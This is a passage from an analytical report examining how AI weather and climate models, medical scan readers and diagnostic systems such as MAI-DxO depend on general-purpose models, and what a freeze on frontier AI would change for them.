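A lower score is better. If three forecasts give 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the actual temperature is 20, the score is 1.33 − 0.89 = 0.44. Three forecasts of 21 degrees score 1 because they are identical and wrong. Forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 score 2.22 because they are too spread out. On weather from 2019, GenCast scored better than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, and on 99.8% of those more than 36 hours ahead. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced the method behind Google's later WeatherNext 2, describes GenCast as the first learned model to beat ENS clearly at high resolution.

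Google's researchers ran these tests themselves, on past weather. ECMWF's own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has faced a harder test because it runs every day beside the physics-based system. The single-forecast version entered full service on 25 February 2025 and the ensemble on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, found that AIFS's errors several days ahead were typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of the physics-based forecasts. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra range. AIFS also placed tropical cyclones more accurately but made them too weak, so its intensity errors were generally larger.

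*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness with heavy rain. The single-forecast version predicts too few days with more than 10 mm, which the paper attributes to blurring and the coarser grid. AIFS can still predict some events unlike anything in its training data. It predicted the record-breaking US Gulf Coast snowstorm of January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS did.

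### The newest models

ECMWF replaced both versions of AIFS with AIFS v2 on 12 May 2026. The new version also forecasts snow cover and ocean waves. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that its errors in wave height are around 10% lower than those of the newest physics-based model. In December ECMWF began experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead, described in *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026).

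Google's WeatherNext 3 is now the most accurate global model on most measures. Earlier models started only from an analysis, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere that is 6 to 12 hours old by the time they can use it. As Rasp, Babenko and colleagues explain in *WeatherNext 3* (2026), the new model also uses satellite images about an hour old, so it can produce a new forecast every hour. It also learned directly from weather station data, and can estimate temperatures between stations.

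In a live comparison from 1 July to 11 August 2026, WeatherNext 3's upper-atmosphere errors were about 10% lower than the AIFS ensemble's in the first week of the forecast. The gain over WeatherNext 2, released a little over a year earlier, was about 5%, or six extra hours of forecast range. That is about twice the traditional pace of improvement, which is one day per decade. The measured gains for rain depend on the reference data. When Rasp and colleagues scored short-range forecasts against a satellite record that was also used in training, errors were up to 60% lower than those of earlier global models, but against independent rain gauges they were only about 10% lower. They did not test extreme rainfall because they had too few cases. Individual forecasts also show faint hexagons left over from the mesh.

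Others can use some of these advances. Google DeepMind announced in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that it was releasing a model that can give an extra day of warning.

### Energy per forecast

A learned model uses far less energy per forecast than a conventional system. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), which assesses weather data for renewable energy in the Alps, reports that AIFS is about 1,000 times as efficient. Moldovan and colleagues report that a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one A100 chip. At the chip's maximum power of 400 watts, that is about 17 watt-hours, a fraction of a laptop battery's capacity.

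Training AIFS took about three days, probably on 64 chips, which would use about 1,800 kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling. If a physics-based forecast really takes 1,000 times as much energy as one from AIFS, about 110 AIFS forecasts, or one month's worth at four a day, would save as much energy as the training used.

The comparison flatters AIFS somewhat, because the IFS has a finer grid. As learned models add detail, they also need more computing:

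| Model | Forecast length | Grid spacing | Time for one forecast | Chips | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 10 days | 0.25° | Under 1 minute | 1 TPU v4 | Under 1 |
| AIFS Single | 10 days | 0.25° | 2.5 minutes | 1 A100 | 2.5 |
| GenCast | 15 days | 0.25° | 8 minutes | 1 TPU v5 | 8 |
| WeatherNext 3 | 15 days | 0.1° at the surface | 6.3 minutes | 4 TPU v5p | 25 |

The chips differ in speed, so the last column is only a rough guide. Running a full WeatherNext 3 ensemble of 64 forecasts every hour would keep about 27 chips busy, which is still very few for a forecast of the whole world. ECMWF still has to run its physics-based system because AIFS needs the analysis. For now, extra forecasts take little computing, but AI does little to reduce the existing electricity bill.

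### Why climate is harder than weather

Weather forecasts rarely involve conditions far outside the historical record. The oceans and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air hardly change in ten days, and each new forecast starts from fresh observations, which correct the errors of the last one. Forecasters also find out within days whether they were right.

A climate projection has none of these advantages. It has to show how the atmosphere would behave with more carbon dioxide than any weather station has recorded, and nobody can check the result until it is too late to be useful. A model that moves in six-hour steps needs about 108,000 of them to get from 2026 to 2100, compared with 40 for a ten-day forecast, so a tiny imbalance in energy or water can build up until the simulated climate is wrong.

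A fault in AIFS shows how a learned model can fail when conditions change. Soon after it entered service, its maps showed blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which staff nicknamed "rain pox". ECMWF (2026) traced the fault to an update of the physics-based system that had changed the soil moisture in AIFS's starting data. Because rain wets soil, the two occur together in the archive, and AIFS had learned to predict rain from wet soil. Engineers corrected the data and retrained the model to give soil moisture less weight. They could fix the fault because the false rain was easy to see, but a similar false link in a projection for 2100 might go unnoticed.

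NeuralGCM, from Google Research, is designed to reduce this risk by combining physics and learning. A conventional program solves the equations for large-scale air movement, and a neural network replaces the parameterisations for clouds and other small processes. The developers wrote the physics program so that forecast errors can be traced back to the network's weights, which allowed the two parts to be trained together. Price and colleagues describe its ensemble forecasts as competitive with operational ones, but on a grid of 1.4 degrees, about 150 km. They expect serious difficulty in scaling it up. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival based partly on NeuralGCM.

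The climate results are more mixed. Of the 37 NeuralGCM simulations of 1980 to 2020, 22 stayed stable for all 40 years. Those 22 reproduced the observed warming of the air, but they used observed sea surface temperatures, which already contain much of that warming. The model is not reliable for a much warmer world.

Climate emulators learn to imitate a physics-based climate model and then run much faster than it does. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, can simulate about 1,500 years of weather in a day. Scientists could use such an emulator to estimate how often a very rare flood occurs, which would take a physics-based model far too long. ACE2 reproduces the effects of El Niño and the warming of the past 80 years. But when its developers changed carbon dioxide and sea temperature separately, some of its responses were unrealistic.

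The developers then trained a version on physics-based simulations with normal, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. It closely matched the physics-based model when tested on tripled carbon dioxide, which was not in its training data. But when they quadrupled carbon dioxide suddenly, the simulated atmosphere shifted to its new state much too fast and violated conservation of energy. The emulator could simulate climates between those in its training data, but could not reliably simulate the change from one climate to another.

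A larger language model would not directly solve this problem, since no text contains measurements of the climate in 2100. It might help scientists write better physics programs, which could produce better training data.

### What the field borrows from the AI industry

AI weather and climate models do not build on general-purpose models, so one of the four routes of dependence does not apply to them. The training data for WeatherNext 3 includes reanalysis, satellite images, rainfall estimates, station reports and past cyclone tracks, but no text. ECMWF trained the second AIFS ensemble on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, and then on its own more recent analyses. Most of this data comes from public bodies.

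Of the AI weather and climate models, Microsoft's Aurora most resembles a general-purpose model, but only in how its developers trained it. They trained it on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and detailed weather forecasts. It outperformed existing operational systems at each. Language-model developers made this two-stage approach popular, but none of Aurora's 1.3 billion weights came from a language model.

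The field borrows methods much more heavily. AIFS and WeatherNext 3 both use transformers, and GenCast uses diffusion. But many recent gains have come from work on weather itself. For example, the first operational version of AIFS predicted rain much better than its predecessor, mainly because its developers added a final layer that turns negative rainfall values into zero. This left the rest of the network free to use negative values as a sign of dry weather. When Moldovan and colleagues retrained the model without this layer, nearly all of the improvement disappeared. They attribute most of the model's other gains to more training data.

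Language models also help with programming, which may benefit climate science more than weather forecasting. Many climate models are large, old programs written in Fortran, which few young scientists learn and which does not run easily on modern AI chips such as GPUs. In 2024 Anthony Zhou, Linnia Hawkins and Pierre Gentine used GPT-4 to translate the photosynthesis part of a major American climate model into Python. The translation could run on a GPU, which made it up to 100 times faster. Photosynthesis is only a small part of such a model, and the researchers still had to check and correct GPT-4's work. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and scientists would still have much better translators than that if general-purpose AI were frozen today.

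Data analysis is at an earlier stage. Modigliani, Pidduck and Quintino report in *From question to forecast* (2026) that ECMWF is exploring "skills" for AI agents, which could help people find and use its data. The skills could save users time but would not make the forecasts more accurate.

AI weather models need modest hardware by the standards of the AI industry. ECMWF trained AIFS on Leonardo, a public European supercomputer in Italy. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026) describes a trial in which public institutions run AI forecasts on machines similar to desktop computers. WeatherNext 3 needed much more hardware. Its two copies each took a week to train, on an average of about 370 chips.

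Corporate laboratories are the field's most important link to the AI industry. Google built GraphCast, GenCast, NeuralGCM and WeatherNext, and Microsoft built Aurora. ECMWF can now produce its daily forecasts without these models. It stopped running outside models in real time when it introduced AIFS v2 (ECMWF, 2026). It develops AIFS with open-source software that several national weather services share, and publishes the weights.

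### What a freeze would change, and what would do more harm

A freeze on frontier models would not stop any of these forecasts. ECMWF could keep improving AIFS with the data, software and chips it already has. Scientists would miss out on better programming tools and perhaps some new methods, and that loss would matter more for climate models than for weather forecasts.

The loss would be larger if the freeze led Google to close its weather research. WeatherNext 3 recently led AIFS by 10%, which is worth roughly half a day of forecast range if a 5% improvement is worth six hours. Users would lose that half-day if the service shut down, along with whatever Google would have developed next. ECMWF might eventually catch up, especially if it hired some of Google's researchers.

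A limit on the size of training runs could also affect future weather models. By the formula used for GraphCast, training each copy of WeatherNext 3 took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 16 times as much as GraphCast and a seventh of the limit in MIRI's proposed ban. Another 16-fold increase would put a weather model over that limit.

Rules that made retraining difficult would do damage sooner. AIFS starts its forecasts from the physics-based analysis, so it has to be retrained when that analysis changes. Clare and colleagues found that the upgrade of May 2026 would have raised the old version's errors in air temperature near the ground by up to 20%. ECMWF avoided most of this increase by retraining on five months of trial data from the new system. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) still found errors in Arctic temperature about 30% higher than before when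 they scored each version against its own analysis. They expect more data to help. Against observations, the AIFS ensemble generally remained better than the physics-based forecast in the Arctic.

Cuts to observations would harm every kind of forecast. In a 2019 experiment, ECMWF left out all aircraft reports, and errors in its short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising altitude rose by up to 15%. The largest increase matched the upper end of the typical gains from AIFS. In 2025 the US National Weather Service reduced or suspended balloon launches at about ten sites because it was short of staff.

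Losing reanalysis data would cause harm more slowly. Lam and colleagues trained versions of GraphCast on data ending in different years and tested them all on data from 2021. The version trained on data up to the end of 2017 was still competitive with HRES, but versions trained on more recent data were more accurate. Without new reanalysis data, existing models would gradually become less accurate as the climate changes, and developers would have less data to train new ones.

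ECMWF is also testing AI-DOP, a version of AIFS that learns only from observations, without reanalysis (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). It starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of observations and can produce one within minutes of new data arriving, but so far it uses observations from only some of the available instruments. If it succeeds, forecasters will depend less on the physics-based system and even more on the satellites, balloons and weather stations that governments pay for.

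## Do AI systems that read medical scans need general-purpose models?

Most AI systems that read medical scans learn from images that doctors have labelled, and almost none of those on sale in the United States contain a language model. These systems would still work under a freeze on frontier models, and their developers could keep improving them. A freeze could have more effect on newer products that draft a radiologist's report, because the part that writes the text usually starts as a general-purpose model.

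### How developers make a scan reader

To build a system that reads scans, a developer starts with past scans for which it already knows whether the patient had the disease. For breast cancer, these might be 100,000 mammograms, with biopsy results for the suspicious ones and records showing no cancer in the following years for the rest. Radiologists often outline the tumours by hand as well. A neural network takes the pixels of a scan and produces a score, say between 0 and 1, for one finding. Training adjusts the network's weights until scans with cancer tend to score higher than scans without it.

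The developer then chooses a cut-off score above which the software alerts a doctor. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer. With a cut-off of 0.5, the software might flag 8 of the 10, along with 50 of the 990 healthy women. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it detects, would be 80%, and its specificity, the share of healthy women it does not flag, would be about 95%. A cut-off of 0.3 might detect a ninth cancer but flag 150 healthy women.

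Developers then validate the network on scans it has not seen, ideally from other hospitals with other machines. Systems often perform poorly at this stage. *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026) describes prostate models that match experts across several countries but whose performance can fall sharply depending on the quality of a hospital's scans.

This method is slow because each disease needs its own labels. Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, says training usually takes two years per disease, according to *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻. The finished model cannot recognise any other disease.

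### What the American regulator has cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell such software as a medical device. Most companies use a route called 510(k), in which they show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 84 of them through 510(k). The other two were new kinds of device and used a route called De Novo.

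The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, about 1,230 (76%) of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Not all of these devices look for disease. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Ruiz and Lotter, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that image analysis was the most common use, but more than 100 devices used AI to generate data, for example to sharpen a scan.

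None of those 1,016 involved a language model. In June 2026, the company UpDoc announced clearance for software in which a language model talks to patients with diabetes, though it does not read scans. The model collects information such as blood sugar readings, while the insulin doses follow a physician's written rules (IntuitionLabs, *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device*). Mesko (2026) is therefore mistaken in writing, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, that no authorised device involved a language model as of September 2026.

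The true number could be somewhat higher. The FDA finds devices for its list mainly by searching their summaries for AI terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. It plans to look for ways to tag products that contain language models. Some software also falls outside the legal definition of a device. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that guidance from January 2026 could put more radiology language models outside that definition.

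### The MASAI trial

Clearance shows that software performs as its maker describes, but not whether it improves care. The best evidence on that comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports the final results.

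Two radiologists normally read every Swedish screening mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with Transpara, a specialised program from ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Lund University explains that the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and that the program marked suspicious spots for them. Only examinations with a score of 10 went to two readers. The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear.

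| | Reading with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, without more false alarms. The effect on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is less certain. There were only 82 cases with AI and 93 without, so the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more. Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, writes that AI reduced these diagnoses by 12%. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes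 the result more accurately in its headline. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers as "noninferior", and the top of the range fell just inside that limit.

Longer follow-up is also needed to show how many of the extra cancers found at screening were worth finding early. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers also raises the measured sensitivity, which here is the share of all detected cancers that were found at screening, 338 / (338 + 82). The saving in radiologists' time is much more certain, and it came from a program that contains no language model.

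### How well general-purpose models read scans

A chatbot can now suggest a diagnosis from an X-ray, although it wasn't built to do so. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from Ashoka University in India, tests this ability on difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes the first version, which had 50 cases and required the reader to name the disease from the images. GPT-5 did best among five frontier models but scored well below trainee radiologists. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues gave the same cases to Google's new model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). The model correctly diagnosed an appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a folded bowel.

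| Test | Reader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RadLE, 50 cases | Qualified radiologists | 83% correct |
| | Trainee radiologists | 45% |
| | GPT-5 | 30% |
| | Gemini 3.0 Pro, ordinary web version | 51% |
| | Gemini 3.0 Pro, with more time to reason | 57% |
| RadLE 2.0, 200 cases | Radiologists | 988.7 of 2,000 points |
| | Claude Fable 5, best of 16 models | 758 points |

The second version also measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first among the models, with about 77% of the radiologists' score. Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model, nearly as many as the radiologists.

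That near-tie does not mean the models caught up with radiologists between the two tests. Gemini 3 Pro had been 26 percentage points behind radiologists on the first set of cases, so most of the change must come from the new cases, the new panel of radiologists or the way the questions were asked. The rise from 30% to 57% on the original cases is better evidence of progress. No later model in the second test was more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, though some were better at judging their own uncertainty.

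Easier tests can make the models seem more capable than they are. Morton reports in *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* that in August 2025 the best general-purpose model matched expert radiologists on a radiology society's Case of the Day questions. Those questions are multiple choice, so a model can get some right by guessing. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because a model that can answer without using the image may score well on a test and still misread a patient's scan.

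*ABRA* (2026) tests models' ability to read scans separately from their ability to use radiology software. The models had to open scans, mark lesions and file results in real radiology software. In one version, a perfect detector supplied the findings. In the other, the models had to find the lesions themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 out of 1 for marking lesions with the detector's help and 0.02 without it. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.98 to 0.03. Both could use the software almost perfectly but could barely find lesions on their own. A hospital could therefore get good results by pairing one of these models with a specialised detector, and the pair would improve whenever the detector did.

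Direct comparisons between general and medical models seem to conflict. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026) found that frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed brain scans better than language models with extra medical training. But *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, November 2026) presented Neuro-VL, a medical model that beat both frontier models and other medical models at diagnosing brain and spine scans and writing reports on them. Neuro-VL was also harder to mislead with a false clinical assumption than leading models from OpenAI and Google.

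The likely explanation is that Neuro-VL learned from nearly one million examinations in routine care, which hospitals keep private and AI companies mostly cannot get. *Generalist AI Models Trained on Routine Hospital Imaging Improve Neurological Diagnosis* (GMJ News, 2026) describes a Nature Medicine study consistent with this, in which ordinary hospital scans were a better basis for medical AI than curated research collections. General-purpose models are catching up with radiologists on puzzle cases and have overtaken many small medical models, but they have not caught up with models trained on very large hospital archives.

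### What newer systems take from general-purpose models

Companies often call their newer scan readers "foundation models", meaning that one model learns from broad data and then supports many tasks. That data can be broad and still come from a single kind of scan. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that the FDA cleared a program that finds lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other problems. Its developers trained it on many chest X-rays, so it is general only across chest X-rays.

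DAMO Academy's RADAR checks CT scans for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. Its developers trained it on scans and the reports radiologists had already written about them, so doctors did not have to outline each condition. The model first locates an organ, such as the pancreas, and then learns to connect the organ's appearance with the report's description of it. On almost 40,000 real examinations, it gave a higher score to a patient with a condition than to one without it about 91% of the time, averaged across the conditions. It also outperformed 23 of 26 radiologists on scans from 300 patients, although the radiologists did not have the medical histories they would normally use. 澎湃新闻 reports that radiologists using RADAR caught about 10% more disease and spent 31% less time on each case. Anyone can download the model's weights.

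Systems that draft whole reports usually have three parts. An image network turns the scan into lists of numbers, a small connecting network converts these into a form a language model can process, and the language model writes the text. Before Neuro-VL, Hollon's group at the University of Michigan built an image network called NeuroVFM from 5.24 million brain scans and joined it to an open-source language model. Google's MedGemma uses more general-purpose AI, because its image network also began as a general-purpose model.

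| System | What reads the scan | What general-purpose AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Transpara | A network trained on mammograms | Nothing |
| DAMO RADAR | A network trained on abdominal CT scans and reports | Possibly help with processing the reports during training |
| NeuroVFM with a report writer | A network trained on brain scans | The language model that writes the report |
| MedGemma | A general image network with further medical training | The language model and the starting weights of the image network |
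| A chatbot with an uploaded X-ray | The general-purpose model itself | Everything |

Products that draft radiology reports are close to the American market but not yet on it. The FDA gave "breakthrough" status to Cognita's chest X-ray model in March 2026, Aidoc's First Read in June and Harrison.ai's report writer in November. This status gives a company regular contact with the regulator but does not clear its product for sale. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) cites preliminary data in which Cognita's model made reading 18% more efficient. First Read uses Aidoc's own image model (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026).

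Under a freeze, companies could keep using today's language models, which already write well enough for a radiology report. The ABRA results suggest that improving how models read images would help more than improving their writing. Developers can improve image reading by training on more hospital scans, unless a compute limit also includes the compute used to train the original language model.

### What keeps hospitals from using more of it

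Radiologists need help with a growing workload. In the United Kingdom, imaging grew by 8% in 2024 and the number of radiologists by 4.7%, according to Royal College of Radiologists figures in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. At that rate, each radiologist's workload rises by about 3% a year. If breast screening followed the same trend, the 44% cut in reading workload that existing software achieved in the MASAI trial would offset nearly two decades of growth.

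Hospitals still have reasons to hesitate, however. Few products have been tested in a trial like MASAI, and a hospital with older scanners cannot assume that it will get the published results. A hospital also has to recover the cost through saved time or extra patients unless an insurer pays extra for the AI. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has done so for some AI that alerts doctors to strokes, as AI Health Global's *FDA-Cleared AI Health Tools* notes.

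Software must also work with the hospital's own systems, collecting scans from the archive and returning its findings to the screen where the radiologist works. It must keep performing well when the hospital buys a new scanner. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, reports that radiologists are discussing whether private practices can monitor this performance effectively. Radiologists also face legal risks when they use the software. If they dismiss a correct alert, a patient's lawyer can use the record of that decision, and if they accept a wrong one, they are still responsible for the report they sign.

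AI-drafted reports add the risk that doctors will accept fluently written mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest imaging study in which good explanations from a language model led readers to take correct advice but could also lead them to trust wrong suggestions. Expertise partly protected readers from this. The FDA (2026) is still working out how to regulate generative AI devices and asked for public comments in August.

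A freeze on frontier models would remove none of these obstacles, since paying for software and deciding who is liable for a missed tumour don't depend on how good general-purpose AI is. But it might ease one problem, which is that a medical product's behaviour could change when an outside company updates the model underneath it, even if the product's maker has done nothing. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* notes that the FDA asks what should happen in such cases. With a frozen model, a hospital could test the product once and rely on the result for longer.

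If a law forced hospitals to give up a model they already use, doctors might perform worse than they did before they had it. The Decoder cites a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using AI.

The main loss from a freeze would be future general-purpose models that read scans well without training on a large hospital archive for each disease. This would matter most for rare diseases, where even a big hospital may have only a handful of examples to train on, and for clinics with no radiologist, where a model worse than a specialist could still be better than the care available.

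## Do AI systems that reason about a patient's case need general-purpose models?

AI systems that reason about a patient's case do need general-purpose models. A system that can question a patient with almost any complaint, order tests and reach a diagnosis is built around a general-purpose language model and gets most of its skill from it. No other use of AI in medicine depends on general-purpose AI so directly. Hospitals would suffer badly if a law took away existing models. A law that only prevented new ones would harm them less, at least for some years, because clinics still use very little of what current models can do.

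### The layers of a diagnostic system

Developers build such a system in layers, starting with a general-purpose model. On top of it, they add instructions and a program that determines what to ask the model next. A search tool finds relevant passages in treatment guidelines and the patient's record and adds them to the model's input. The last layer consists of safety checks, such as a rule that blocks a dose too high for a child or a requirement that a doctor approve every prescription.

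Suppose a man has been coughing for three weeks. The program sends his complaint and record to the model, which suggests asking about night sweats and weight loss. He has both. The search tool adds the national guideline on tuberculosis, the model recommends a test of his phlegm, and a doctor approves it. A hospital could write or replace every part of this system except the model.

From the 1960s, researchers tried to do without general-purpose models by building programs that calculated the probability of each disease from the patient's symptoms. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) note in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that such programs reached expert level in kidney disease, pathology and trauma. But experts had to supply the probabilities that linked each finding to each disease, and this work kept the programs from being widely used. Penda Health, a company that runs clinics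 in Nairobi, had a similar problem with decision trees in its record system. The trees gave useful reminders about common conditions but could not cover the variety of patients who came in each day. A language model has learned about thousands of diseases from text, so nobody has to supply the probabilities or write the decision trees.

### How MAI-DxO reaches a diagnosis

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a program that runs on top of another company's language model. It gathers evidence step by step, whereas most medical AI takes in a patient's symptoms, test results and scans all at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

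A single language model plays five doctors who discuss the case. "Dr. Hypothesis" lists the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. "Dr. Checklist" makes sure the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then asks the patient questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives a diagnosis.

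To test the system, Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive simulations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals further facts only on request. If the doctor or AI being tested orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper generates a made-up result that fits the case, because "not available" would hint that they were on the wrong track. A third model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one. It counts a diagnosis as correct if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on only five.

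The simulation also adds up the cost of each case. Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and each test costs what a large American health system charged for it in 2023. The total excludes the cost of running the model, which was about 15 cents per case.

One simulated patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the orchestrator, OpenAI's model o3 suspected a harmful reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. With the orchestrator, the same model considered from the start that he might have swallowed something in the hospital. When it asked about hand sanitiser, he admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed this, for a total cost of $795.

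### The results of October 2026

*Science* published newer results on 22 October 2026, mostly with GPT-5 as the underlying model. MAI-DxO solved 83% of the 304 hard cases. General physicians solved 36% when they could consult reference works and the internet, and 22% when they could not. The researchers also added 325 emergency department cases that were more typical, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the cost of each version on the hard cases, and *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) gives the cost of GPT-5 alone.

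| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| General physicians with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | about $8,400 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5, no budget | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5, moderate budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5, tight budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

The models probably did not just repeat published answers from their training data. In the 2025 version of the study, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older cases.

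However, the comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone and by text, while a hospital would send cases this difficult to specialists or discuss them in a team. The system's task was also easier than a doctor's in some ways, because it read well-prepared case histories and never had to examine anyone, look at a scan or deal with a patient who forgot an important symptom.

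The hard cases also included only patients who were ill. A system that wrongly suspected a rare disease in 5% of healthy people would send 50 of every 1,000 for needless tests, but its score here would not change. The study also did not cover treatment and, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), cannot show whether patients would end up healthier.

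### How much of the accuracy comes from each layer?

Microsoft ran the same cases on many models, with and without the orchestrator. The o3 figures below come from the 2025 version of the study and the rest from the 2026 version.

| Cases | Underlying model | Model alone | With MAI-DxO | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 |
| Hard | o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% | 3.3 |
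| Hard | GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4.3 |
| Hard | GPT-5.5 | about 72% | almost 87% | about 15 |
| Emergency | GPT-5 | about 80% | 80.3% | close to 0 |
| Emergency | GPT-5.5 | about 85% | about 85% | close to 0 |

The average gain in the 2025 version was 11 points. Weak models gained most because the orchestrator makes them keep a list of possible diseases and look for evidence against their first diagnosis, which strong models more often do unprompted.

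Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small, cheap model. A developer who started with it alone and ended with GPT-5 and the orchestrator would go from 46.4% to 83.2%, a gain of 36.8 points. The share that belongs to each layer depends on the order of the two changes:

- If the developer changes the model first, the model adds 32.5 points and the orchestrator 4.3.
- If the developer adds the orchestrator first, the orchestrator adds about 22.6 points and the model 14.2.

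The better model contributes about 23 points and the orchestrator about 13, averaged over both orders of adding them, so nearly two-thirds of the gain comes from the general-purpose model. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the orchestrator still scored about 10 points below GPT-5 without it. On the emergency cases, which are closer to everyday medicine, the model accounted for nearly all of the accuracy.

A newer model isn't always better, though. Without the orchestrator, GPT-5.5 scored about 7 points lower on the hard cases than GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. A hospital that used GPT-5 alone and accepted its supplier's upgrade could have got worse diagnoses for such patients.

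### Evidence from real clinics and patients

Penda Health provided some of the first large-scale evidence from everyday care. Its early assistant, based on a language model, improved some care, but the company needed a version that would step in at the right moments without tiring staff with constant alerts. It then built *AI Consult* on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks the clinician's notes in the background at important points in a visit and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to look at a red warning but still makes the decision.

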